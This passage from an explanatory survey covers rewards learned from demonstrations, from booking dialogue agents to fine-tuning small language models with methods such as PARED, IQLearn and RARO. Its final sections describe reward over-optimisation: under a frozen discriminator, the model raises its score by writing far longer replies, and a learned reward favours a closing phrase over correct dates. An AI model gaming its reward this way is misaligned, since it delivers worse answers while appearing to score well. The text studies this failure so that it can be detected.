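AIRL trains its reward through a classifier, but step 3 adjusts the reward directly. In a test with simulated users, this raised the success rate from 80.5% to 86.5%. Scoring each turn had a larger effect, since success fell to 76.4% when the researchers added up the same rewards and gave the total only at the end of the dialogue.

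The recordings came from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 conversations with 71,544 turns, covering seven domains, including hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. One person played the customer and followed written instructions, which sometimes changed partway through. The instructions make it possible to score a conversation, which succeeds only if the system provides all the information the customer requested and every booking meets the customer's constraints.

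GDPL was compared with four other methods. Three trained on the hand-written reward described earlier, which gives an 80-point bonus for success and a penalty for each turn. One of these three used PPO, the same algorithm as GDPL. The fourth method was Liu and Lane's ALDM. In the table, the rule-based simulator follows a hand-written program, while the neural simulator learned from recordings.

| Agent | Reward | Turns (rule-based simulator) | Success (rule-based simulator) | Success (neural simulator) |
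|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MBCM | hand-written | 3.0 | 28.9% | not tested |
| ACER | hand-written | 10.5 | 50.8% | 18.6% |
| PPO | hand-written | 9.8 | 59.1% | 18.3% |
| ALDM | learned, whole conversation | 12.5 | 61.2% | 16.4% |
| GDPL | learned, each turn | 7.6 | 86.5% | 19.7% |

With the rule-based simulator, GDPL beat PPO by 27 percentage points, even though PPO's hand-written reward was computed from the customer's true goal and GDPL's reward was not. GP-MBCM illustrates the danger of penalizing each turn. It packed many acts into each turn to keep conversations short, and most of the conversations failed. In one conversation, the user asked for a hotel's area and the PPO agent gave the hotel's name, then gave it again each time the user repeated the question. GDPL answered correctly on the same task.

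GDPL was not necessarily better at the job than a person, even though the human conversations in the test set succeeded only 75.0% of the time. The human clerks met the booking constraints more often, scoring 95% against GDPL's 84%. They did worse on providing information, and Takanobu and colleagues suggest that this was because the people playing customers, unlike simulated customers working from a list, forgot to ask for some of it.

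### Comparing the learned reward with success

Because every conversation had a known goal, Takanobu and colleagues could check the learned reward against the intended objective. In 1,000 conversations, the total learned reward averaged 11.2 for the 865 that succeeded and −71.6 for the 135 that failed. The reward estimator never received the success scores, so this gap is evidence that human recordings contain information about the goal.

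Some of the difference between these averages may come from adding up low rewards over many turns, since most long conversations failed. The conversations also all came from the agent that had trained on this reward, so they can't show how the reward would score kinds of bad conversations that this agent never produced.

The rewards for single turns are harder to interpret. In one example, the agent finds a restaurant, gives its address, books a table, and then arranges a train. The rewards for its seven turns are −0.94, −0.91, −0.39, −0.33, −0.18, 0.25 and 1.1. The second turn earned −0.91 even though it gave the user the address they had just asked for. The rewards seem to measure how far the conversation has progressed more than whether each reply was good. This can be useful for training, but a company that treated the rewards as a measure of what customers value would wrongly conclude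 that customers dislike getting addresses.

### Does the advantage last?

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, reran GDPL on the same recordings with the same type of rule-based simulator. It succeeded in 79.3% of conversations, while PPO with the hand-written reward reached 86.1%. They attributed GDPL's lower score to the instability of adversarial training. But GDPL had fallen by only seven points from the earlier test, while PPO had improved by 27 points with essentially the same reward formula. PPO's improvement is as large as GDPL's whole original advantage, so much of that advantage may have come from how well each team set up the baseline.

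Hou and colleagues proposed a multi-level reward that is learned from the recordings before the agent trains and then stays fixed. It scores an action's domain, act and slot separately, and the later scores count for less if the earlier ones are low. For instance, an agent that books a train without the user's confirmation gets credit for talking about trains but not for booking. They added this score to the hand-written reward, so the designers' definition of success remained part of the training.

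The effect depended on the learning algorithm. With a deep Q-network, success rose from 84.3% to 99.0%. With PPO, it rose from 86.1% to 87.9% under one way of combining the three scores and fell to 80.6% under the other. The researchers also tested whether the reward could separate human actions from wrong ones, and it was right 87% of the time. But the wrong actions came from other domains, such as a hotel reply to a question about trains, so the test didn't include the harder problem of telling CONFIRM from BOOK within a single hotel conversation.

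### Simulated and real users

All of these success rates were measured with simulated users. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the two main types of user simulator. An agenda-based simulator, like the rule-based one above, draws a random goal and follows fixed rules to work through a stack of things to say and ask. A data-driven simulator is a model trained on recorded conversations to produce the user's next reply.

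The choice of simulator had a greater effect on success than the choice of reward. With the neural simulator, every agent in the GDPL study failed at least 80% of the time, and GDPL's lead over the best hand-written reward shrank to about one percentage point. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulator, which sometimes gave unreasonable replies. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish which simulator better predicts success with real customers. Kwan and colleagues report that researchers have no clear way to define how closely a simulator resembles real users.

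Success in simulation carries over to real users to some extent. Earlier researchers who used hand-written rewards found that results with simulated users agreed with results with real ones. But real customers differ from simulated ones in ways that matter particularly for learned rewards. The simulated user kept asking the PPO agent for the hotel's area, when a real customer would have hung up. Because the simulator doesn't model annoyance, testing with it can't show whether a learned reward takes annoyance into account.

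The simulated users also communicated in dialogue acts, so the agents never had to handle a misheard word or a badly phrased request. The 2010 experiment included such errors. Without them, an agent has much less reason to ask for confirmation, and one that rarely does may score well in the simulator but book the wrong hotel for a caller on a bad line.

To evaluate GDPL, Takanobu and colleagues also hired online workers to read and compare pairs of simulated conversations, which the researchers had turned into English with templates. On task success, the workers preferred GDPL to PPO in 59 of 100 pairs and PPO in 10, with 31 draws. This supports the automatic scores, since the workers could see whether the agent had met the stated goal. But they only read the conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent would respond to what they might have said to it.

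### Open-ended chat

Open-ended conversation has no task outcome, such as a completed booking, to check. Li and colleagues tried to learn a reward for this kind of conversation from film scripts. Their data set, MovieTriples, contains about 157,000 three-turn training dialogues from more than 600 films. The program reads the first two turns and writes the third.

Researchers wanted to fix a well-known fault of chatbots. A model that learns to predict likely replies tends to settle on ones like "I don't know", which fit almost any remark. Adversarial training was meant to help but could make things worse. SeqGan, an adversarial chatbot from 2017, used a discriminator that scored complete replies, so the program had to estimate each word's contribution by finishing the sentence in several ways. The resulting rewards were sparse and unstable, and such a chatbot could collapse into giving the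 same reply to everything, sometimes an ungrammatical one. In one published example, SeqGan answers a declaration of affection by repeating "you" several times.

The new method, DG-AIRL, made two changes. Its reward model assigns a reward to each word, given the conversation so far and the words already written. Its training objective also includes an entropy bonus, which works against such a collapse. To separate the effects of the two changes, Li and colleagues also built DG-AIL, which has the entropy bonus but keeps SeqGan's type of discriminator.

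Human judges compared replies to the same film dialogue. They preferred DG-AIRL to a standard model trained by copying in 44% of pairs, and preferred the standard model in 27%. Against SeqGan the figures were 47% and 28%, and against DG-AIL they were 36% and 27%. In a second test, judges rated replies one at a time:

| Model | Good | Usable but generic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 9% | 22% | 69% |
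| SeqGan | 9% | 21% | 70% |
| DG-AIL | 12% | 29% | 59% |
| DG-AIRL | 13% | 28% | 59% |

DG-AIL already achieved most of the improvement over SeqGan, so that part came from the entropy bonus rather than the word-level reward. DG-AIRL only slightly reduced the share of generic replies among usable ones, from 71% with the copying model to 68%. Its main gain was producing fewer unusable replies, though more than half were still unusable.

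The judges also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. Their Fleiss' kappa was about 0.23, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Li and colleagues think this may be because one or two lines of a film give too little context to judge a reply.

Low agreement among judges matters more here than it would for a booking system, where researchers could still check the booking. The only other test of quality was a measure of similarity to the scripted reply, and the learned reward only distinguished scripted replies from generated ones. Li and colleagues assumed that the people in a dialogue follow a true reward function that guides what they say, but the people in these dialogues are characters whose words a screenwriter chose to serve a story. In one script, a character who is asked "is he a fraud?" answers "how would you ever know?" The line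 may work well in a film, but a person who asked a chatbot the same question would probably want an answer.

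## Rewards learned from demonstrations for large language models

Developers usually train language models on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is simple and reliable. Inferring a reward from the demonstrations takes more computation and can go wrong in more ways, so it is worthwhile only if it improves on SFT with the same demonstrations. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether it does.

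### The divergence that fine-tuning minimises

SFT and adversarial IRL both bring the model's responses closer to the expert's, but they measure closeness differently. Let p(y) be the probability that the expert answers a given prompt with response y, and π(y) the probability that the model does. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log π(y),

where the sums run over all possible responses. It is zero if the model matches the expert exactly and positive otherwise. Training can change only the second sum, which is the average log-probability that the model gives to the expert's responses. Minimising the divergence therefore means making that average as high as possible. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this is exactly what SFT does when it raises the probability of each expert token. Sun and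 van der Schaar reach the same objective whether they start from whole responses or from single tokens.

The reverse divergence swaps the expert and the model:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log π(y) − Σ π(y) log p(y).

The average now runs over responses that the model writes, so we need to know how likely the expert would have been to write them. Recordings don't contain these probabilities, but a discriminator can stand in for them. If it is perfectly trained, D / (1 − D) equals p(y) / π(y), and so

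log D − log(1 − D) = log p(y) − log π(y).

The average of this quantity over the model's responses is the negative of the reverse divergence. AIRL uses this quantity as the reward, so training the policy on it reduces the reverse divergence. GAIL instead reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric between the expert and the model.

Suppose the hotel clerk writes confirmations in a formal or a chatty style, about equally often, and rarely mixes the two in one confirmation. The table shows two policies for a small model that can't keep the styles separate.

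| | Formal | Chatty | Muddled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Model that spreads | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Model that concentrates | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

SFT, which minimises the forward divergence, favours the model that spreads over both styles, while a method that minimises the reverse divergence favours the one that concentrates on one. The forward divergence is large when the model gives almost no probability to something the expert often writes, so a model that covers both styles can have a lower divergence even if many of its replies are muddled. The reverse divergence is large when the model often writes things the expert almost never would, but it rises only a little when the model leaves out the chatty style. Researchers call the first tendency mass-covering and the second mode-seeking.

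The choice of divergence matters only because this model can't copy the clerk exactly. If it could, minimising either divergence would reduce it to zero, and the model would confirm 80% of the time and book at once 20% of the time. A less capable model that concentrates on the clerk's most common action might never book at once. That would help if the clerk made the immediate bookings in haste, but do harm if they reflected good judgement, and neither divergence distinguishes these cases.

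A more basic reason to doubt that an inferred reward can improve on SFT is that IRL and SFT have the same ideal solution if the reward can be any function. In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues write IRL as SFT with the added constraint that the policy must be the best one for some reward, given a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. With an unrestricted reward, this constraint rules nothing out, because every policy π is the best one for the reward β log(π/π_ref), where β is the strength of the penalty. A gain therefore has to come from limiting the reward to a simpler form, adding outside information to it, or training the model on its own responses, which can correct mistakes that the expert never made.

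### Choosing the best of several responses

The least demanding way to use a reward is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Sun and van der Schaar tested an inferred reward this way in 2024. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that the AI company Anthropic assembled to study helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 write the demonstrations. They obtained about 42,700 demonstrations for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they obtained only 25,600 from 42,500 prompts because GPT-4's content filter blocked the rest. Demonstrations were therefore probably missing for many of the prompts where a harmless answer mattered most.

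They trained models that were small even then, GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B, with two billion parameters, for helpfulness. After SFT, they trained a classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's responses from the original model's, and used its score as the reward. They didn't use GPT-4's responses as positive examples, so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn to recognise GPT-4's style. With GPT-4 as the judge, they compared best-of-N selection under this reward with the plain SFT model and with best-of-N selection under a reward trained on human preferences.

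| Task | Inferred reward compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SFT alone | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Preference-trained reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | SFT alone | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Preference-trained reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The comparison with SFT shows that the reward can identify better responses, since picking candidates at random would not improve on SFT. But it also reflects the extra computation used to generate many responses to each prompt. The comparison with the preference-trained reward is fairer because both rewards had this advantage. The inferred reward did better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness, without using any preference labels.

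SFT alone also behaved differently on the two tasks. On harmlessness, GPT-2 scored higher than its demonstrator, GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 filtered out some test prompts instead of answering them. On helpfulness, Gemma stayed below GPT-4. Sun and van der Schaar connect this difference with mass-covering. There are only a few ways to decline a harmful request, so a model can easily cover them all. There are many ways to be helpful, and a small model that tries to cover them all may do none of them well. This explanation fits the results, but the two tasks also used different models.

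They did not then use the reward to train a model. Selection can only choose among responses the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can change what it writes.

### PARED and its eight features

Wiliński and colleagues took this further step in 2026 with PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). Their reward doesn't depend on the text of a response directly. It depends on eight numbers that describe the response:

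- a helpfulness score from 1 to 10
- a harmlessness score from 1 to 10
- the proportions of five topics, which a statistical model computes from the words
- the length in tokens

A separate language model, Gemma 3 27B, gives the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

The discriminator is a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than a neural network. It takes the eight features, their squares and the products of every pair, which makes 44 numbers in all, and computes

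D = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

where z is the list of 44 numbers, w holds their weights and b is a constant. The reward is log D. A developer can read the weights to see which properties raise the reward.

This design extends the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng. If the expert's and the model's averages match on all 44 numbers, the best discriminator outputs one half for every response, and the reward no longer favours any response over another. The model may still differ from the expert in ways that the eight features don't measure. Two booking confirmations with the same scores, topics and length get the same reward, even if only one gives the correct date.

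The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. It went as follows:

1. GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from HH-RLHF twice, once for an adult and once for a child, which gave 4,000 demonstrations.
2. For each audience, the researchers fitted a discriminator to tell the demonstrations from the starting model's responses.
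3. The model wrote four responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning then made responses with above-average rewards more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point.
4. After a short warm-up, the researchers refitted the discriminators before scoring each new batch. The original data and the model's recent responses, together with the matching demonstrations, had equal weight.
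5. Steps 3 and 4 continued for 1,250 updates.

Refitting the discriminator matters because the model changes during fine-tuning. When the discriminator was kept fixed, the model learned to raise its reward by writing longer and longer replies.

To measure quality, Wiliński and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each trained model's responses with those of the original model on 400 new prompts for each audience. Gemini judged each pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the researchers counted the pair as a tie and excluded it from the win rate.

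They ran the same procedure on a second model, Gemma 3 4B, and on a second set of prompts, UltraFeedback, for which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations. They also compared PARED with training the model to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Each pair consisted of a demonstration, treated as the better response, and a response from a model. The table gives win rates against the original model.

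| Training | Qwen, HH-RLHF | Gemma, HH-RLHF | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| PARED after SFT | 85.8% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| Average score without SFT | 72.4% | 68.4% | not tested |
| Average score after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% | not tested |
| DPO without SFT | 46.9% | 47.1% | not tested |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% | not tested |

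The main result is that adding PARED after SFT on Qwen raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, with no overlap between the 95% intervals. The win rate rose from 71.9% to 80.1% for adults and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children. Excluding ties raises the win rates but doesn't create the difference. With each tie counted as half a win, SFT alone scores about 74% and PARED after SFT about 81%. The PARED stage used only the demonstrations' prompts and the inferred reward, so SFT had evidently not extracted everything useful from the demonstrations.

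PARED alone was not a substitute for SFT on this task, reaching only 72.1%. With 500 demonstrations instead of 4,000, however, PARED alone reached 64.6% and SFT alone 57.9%. PARED alone also did better than SFT on UltraFeedback. The choice of features had a large effect. When the researchers removed length as a feature, PARED alone won 84.6% of its comparisons on HH-RLHF, in a separate round of judging.

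PARED and the average score use the same two scores from Gemma 3 27B, so comparing them shows how much the demonstrations contributed to the reward. Without SFT, the two rewards did equally well on Qwen, so learning from GPT-5.1 how to weigh the scores gave no advantage. After SFT, PARED improved Qwen, while maximising the average score made it worse. On Gemma, the average score beat PARED by 14 percentage points after SFT and by 17 without it, so a developer would have got a better model by leaving the demonstrations out of the reward.

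DPO after SFT came fairly close to PARED on Qwen, and their intervals overlap. Much of the gain over SFT therefore doesn't require an explicit reward, although PARED's has the advantage that a developer can inspect it.

The results on Gemma were also weaker in other ways. SFT had no measurable effect on the win rate, and PARED's improvement after SFT came mostly from the answers to children. Still, when the judge compared the two fine-tuned Gemma models directly, the one with PARED won 65.9% of the decided pairs.

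Closer imitation, at least as measured by the eight features, doesn't explain the improvement after SFT. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the model's distribution of these features and the expert's. For Qwen on HH-RLHF, PARED reduced this distance by 69% without SFT. After SFT the distance was already small, and PARED tripled it, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the model's win rate with the judge rose.

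The reward was less effective for choosing among finished responses. For this test, the researchers fitted new discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from the responses of another model, GPT-OSS-20B. Given one response from each model, the discriminator scored GPT-5.1's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, its choice beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of decided comparisons, and the advantage for adults could have been due to chance. The 16 responses tended to be alike, which Wiliński and colleagues think limited the benefit. Distinguishing the expert's responses from another model's is also easier than ranking several responses by the same model.

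### Adding a penalty to fine-tuning

PARED has to generate new responses throughout training, which is slow. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adapting an existing method called IQLearn, which can infer a reward from the recordings alone. Their version minimises, over the expert's tokens,

−log π(a | s) + λ (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))².

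In this formula, s is the text so far, a is the expert's next token, and s′ is the text with that token added. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, which is the only term left when λ is zero.

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. SFT uses only the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. IQLearn interprets each logit as the long-run value of choosing that token, and computes V(s), the value of the text so far, from all the logits. The expression in brackets in the second term is then the reward that the token must have carried for these values to be consistent. Squaring it penalises large rewards, which ties the values at each step to those at the next, so the training of one token depends on what follows it.

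The researchers tested this on summarisation, mathematics and translation, with models of up to three billion parameters. IQLearn gave small improvements in accuracy over SFT and larger ones in the diversity of the model's responses. Although SFT spreads over everything the expert writes, IQLearn need not be less diverse, because mode-seeking is a property of the reverse KL divergence rather than of IRL in general, and IQLearn minimises a different divergence. On the smallest model, one training update took 196 milliseconds with IQLearn and 189 with SFT. A GAIL update took 451 milliseconds, plus about as long again to generate responses. GAIL was also hard to keep stable, and the researchers had to start it from a model already trained with SFT.

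Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether better responses received higher inferred rewards, using a version of IQLearn that trains partly on the model's own output. They computed rank correlations between reward and response quality, where 1 means that both put the responses in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for a standard measure of summary quality, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. For ordinary SFT, the correlations were near zero.

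The measures for summaries and translations count how many words or phrases a response shares with a reference text. A high correlation between the reward and these measures shows that the reward is higher for text resembling the expert's, which is what the method trained it to be. In mathematics, the measure was whether the final answer was correct, and the reward contained little information about correctness. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that correctness is hard to learn because it depends on only a small part of the response.

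### Learning the reward and the policy together

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a full neural reward model instead of using a short list of features. Their method borrows most of its machinery from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and alternates between two steps:

1. The policy trains on the current reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)), which is the maximum-entropy model with the reference model as its starting point.
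2. The reward model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, one response comes from the expert and the other from the current policy, and the training treats the expert's as the better one.

The reward model therefore learns from comparisons that no person had to judge. This works as long as the expert's responses are better than the policy's, which is less safe to assume as the policy improves.

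In the first experiment, a model with one billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. The expert, a model almost seven times as large, wrote 10,000 summaries as demonstrations. After SFT, the small model's summaries beat the expert's in 24% of comparisons, and further training with the inferred reward raised this to 33%. The method used no preference labels of its own, but the expert had been trained with RLHF, so human preferences had already shaped the demonstrations.

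The second experiment started from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, a large set of machine-generated dialogues. Two rounds of training on the same data raised its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of two-turn conversations, from 5.37 to 6.60. The researchers compared this with SPIN, a method that also treats demonstrations as better than the model's responses but uses the model's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second.

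Because the reward model was separate, Zeng, Liu and colleagues could also test it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. Choosing at random would be correct for about half of the pairs.

| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 55.9% |
| After two rounds | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

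The average rose by 14 percentage points, but accuracy on safety fell to chance. This may be because UltraChat consists of ordinary helpful conversations, in which the expert rarely has reason to refuse. Such conversations would provide no basis for rewarding refusals. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop in safety accuracy and might have used the reward to train a less safe model.

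Demonstrations can also supplement human preferences. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues describes Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), a 2024 method that fits one reward to both kinds of data. Its objective is a weighted sum of how well the reward fits the demonstrations and how well it fits the preferences. With a weight of zero on the demonstrations, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF. On RewardBench, adding demonstrations raised the average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. This suggests that demonstrations improve the learned reward only slightly when good preference data are available.

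### Problems with answers that can be checked

Many developers now use a verifier to train models to reason. A verifier is a program that checks whether a final answer is right or whether computer code passes its tests. This method needs neither demonstrations nor preferences, but it works only where a program can check the result.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train reasoning models from expert answers alone. Their method, RARO, trains a critic to tell an expert answer from a model answer when shown both, while the model learns to make this harder. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, RARO nearly matched training with a verifier. Countdown is a useful test because we can compare the inferred reward with a correct one. RARO also outperformed other methods without verifiers in mathematics and in writing poetry,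 where no program could check the answer. However, the critic's judgements are harder to interpret than PARED's weights, and the researchers plan to develop a more interpretable critic.

Feature matching can also work without a discriminator. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) takes its features from the internal activations of a language model that stays fixed during training. The model being trained is rewarded for responses whose average features match those of the demonstrations. On coding and translation, this method matched training with a verifier and was more accurate than SFT. It also predicted held-out expert text better than either. The activations can capture many more differences between responses than PARED's eight features, but they have no names, so a developer can't easily tell what the model is learning to match.

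A third approach keeps the verifier and uses demonstrations to judge what the verifier can't check. Wiliński and colleagues describe one such method, VARL, which Damani, Puri and colleagues published in 2026. A response has to pass the verifier, and a discriminator scores how closely it resembles the demonstrations. This would suit the hotel company. A program can check whether the agent booked the right room, as τ-bench does, and recorded calls can show that good clerks ask for approval first, which τ-bench's score can miss. The inferred reward would then have to represent only the agent's manner, because the verifier would check its success.

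### Who the experts and judges were

In most of these experiments, the expert was a larger language model, the learner was a small one, and another model judged the results.

| Study | Expert | Models trained | Judge or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-4 | GPT-2, Gemma 2B | GPT-4 and public reward models |
| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen 3B, Gemma 4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
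| Zeng, Liu and colleagues, summaries | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4 |
| Zeng, Liu and colleagues, dialogue | UltraChat | Mistral 7B | MT-Bench and other standard tests |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | existing data sets | T5 (up to 3B), PaLM 2 Gecko | overlap with references, correct answers |

Using a model as the expert makes the task easier because the intended objective is already in words. Wiliński and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 written instructions on how to answer adults and children, then tested whether a reward learned from example answers could transfer that objective to another model. Nobody has written down the hotel clerk's objective, and the clerk may also be pursuing a bonus or a quota. A method that recovers the effect of a written instruction may not recover an unstated human goal from behaviour that also has other causes.

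Model judges create a different problem, since they may not prefer the same responses as the people the system is for. Sun and van der Schaar used GPT-4 as both expert and judge, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own. Wiliński and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the expert, the feature scores and the judge from different model families, although models from different families can still favour the same styles.

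One of their examples shows why this is hard to rule out. In a conversation with a child about weapons, the user asks how to use an animal as one. The SFT model declines and suggests talking to a trusted adult. The model with PARED also declines, but adds a list of other things to do, such as physical activity or writing about the problem. A judge might prefer this response because it would help the child more or because a list looks thorough. The win rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and no children or parents took part in the evaluation. The published intervals also account only for the limited number of test prompts, not for variation between training runs.

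These experiments also test little dialogue. The models mostly write a single response to a prompt or to a conversation that someone else has already had. The older booking systems had to keep track of a customer's wishes over many turns, even if the customer was simulated. None of the language models in the table had to do this, so it is uncertain whether a language model trained with an inferred reward would learn when to confirm a booking.

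The trained models are also far smaller than the leading ones. The largest in the table has seven billion parameters, and Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov list scaling RARO to state-of-the-art model sizes as future work. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still described existing alignment algorithms as learning their rewards only from preference data. In describing DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, they mention verifiers, SFT and preference learning, but no reward inferred from demonstrations. Companies may use methods they don't publish, and some of this research comes from companies. Wulfmeier and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and several Amazon researchers worked on *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. But the published evidence for these rewards comes from small models, for which a much stronger expert is always available. A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, so it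 would have to rely on people or on its own models' best work.

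## When the learned reward tracks the wrong features

A discriminator learns to tell the expert's responses from the system's. When its score is used as the reward, training favours whatever features distinguish the expert's responses, whether or not they matter to the user. A quality that appears equally often in both sets of responses adds nothing to the reward, however important it is.

Suppose the hotel clerk ends 90% of written confirmations with "Kind regards", while the agent ends only 10% that way. The clerk gives the correct arrival date 97% of the time and the agent 95%. With a perfectly trained discriminator, the AIRL reward for a response is the logarithm of p/π, where p is the clerk's probability of writing it and π is the agent's. If the two properties are independent, each makes its own contribution:

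| Property | Clerk | Agent | Reward with it minus reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kind regards" | 90% | 10% | ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ 4.39 |
| Correct date | 97% | 95% | ln(0.97/0.95) − ln(0.03/0.05) ≈ 0.53 |

The learned reward gives the closing phrase about eight times as much weight as the correct date, so a confirmation with the phrase and the wrong date scores higher than one with the right date and no phrase.

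### Style and quality

This problem is hard to avoid when the expert and the system are different models, like GPT-4 and the small models in Sun and van der Schaar's 2024 experiments. Their answers differ in small ways, such as verb choice and format. A classifier can use these differences to recognise GPT-4 without learning anything about what makes an answer helpful or harmless.

Sun and van der Schaar compared three ways of choosing the classifier's examples, along with a reward model trained on human preferences:

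| Reward model | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | GPT-4's demonstrations | original model's responses |
| SFT-Demo | GPT-4's demonstrations | fine-tuned model's responses |
| Init-SFT | fine-tuned model's responses | original model's responses |
| Preference-based | preferred responses | rejected responses |

They expected SFT-Demo to be the most vulnerable because, once fine-tuning has brought the small model closer to GPT-4 in quality, style makes up more of the remaining difference. Their remedy was Init-SFT, which compares the same model's responses before and after fine-tuning. Any difference between the two sets must come from what the model learned from the demonstrations.

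In the test, each reward picked the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model, and publicly available reward models scored the choices. Init-SFT did best of the three rewards that used demonstrations and matched or beat the preference-based reward.

However, Init-SFT removes only the habits that the small model failed to copy. Fine-tuning teaches a model the expert's phrases and formatting along with its helpfulness, so the classifier can still reward the phrases. If the fine-tuned hotel agent learned to write "Kind regards", comparing it with the original agent will still lead the classifier to reward that phrase. Init-SFT also works only if fine-tuning improved the model.

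A control experiment by Wiliński and colleagues gives an idea of how much a discriminator's score depends on which model wrote the response. They measured their discriminators by AUC, the probability that a discriminator scores a random expert response above a random response from the system, with 0.5 being chance. The discriminators for adults and children had a combined AUC of 0.875 when distinguishing GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers. The combined AUC was 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the special instructions for adults or children and one without, so more than half of the advantage over chance disappeared. Some of that loss may have reflected quality, since GPT-5.1 is the stronger model, but the discriminator's score doesn't separate quality from authorship.

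### PARED's length experiment

Reinforcement learning can turn a small error in a reward into a large change in behaviour. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward while the responses get worse. Wiliński and colleagues produced a clear case of this with PARED, whose reward depends on eight features of a response, including its length.

Both runs started from the Qwen model after SFT, with discriminators that had been fitted once. The discriminators then stayed frozen in one run, while in the other they were repeatedly refitted to the model's latest responses.

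The frozen discriminators gave length a positive weight. For adults, the terms for length and its square were 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ², where ℓ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises this sum by about 2.4, which multiplies the discriminator's odds that the expert wrote the answer by about ten. The effect also depends on terms that combine length with other features, but nothing in the formula makes the benefit of extra length level off.

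| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length over the first 50 updates | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length over the last 50 updates | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC near the end of training | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The experts' answers averaged 532 tokens, so the model with the frozen reward was moving away from the behaviour it was meant to imitate. By the end, the frozen discriminators scored the model's answer above the expert's about 92% of the time. Before this training, the fine-tuned model had won 79.0% of its comparisons, so training with the frozen reward undid most of the benefit of supervised fine-tuning. In a direct comparison, the model with the refitted reward beat the one with the frozen reward in 84.2% of decided pairs. PARED's penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak to prevent the drift.

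The AUC is a useful warning because a developer can compute it without a judge. A value far below 0.5 means the reward now tends to score the system's responses higher than the demonstrations that were supposed to define good behaviour.

The same experiment without SFT had a milder outcome. Length did not grow out of control under the frozen reward, and the win rates were 67.0% with freezing and 72.1% with refitting. One likely reason is that SFT removes most of the differences the discriminator could learn from. After SFT, its AUC started at only 0.52, so its weights reflected the small differences that remained. PARED after SFT uses the same examples as SFT-Demo, the arrangement Sun and van der Schaar had expected to be most vulnerable.

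### What refitting repairs

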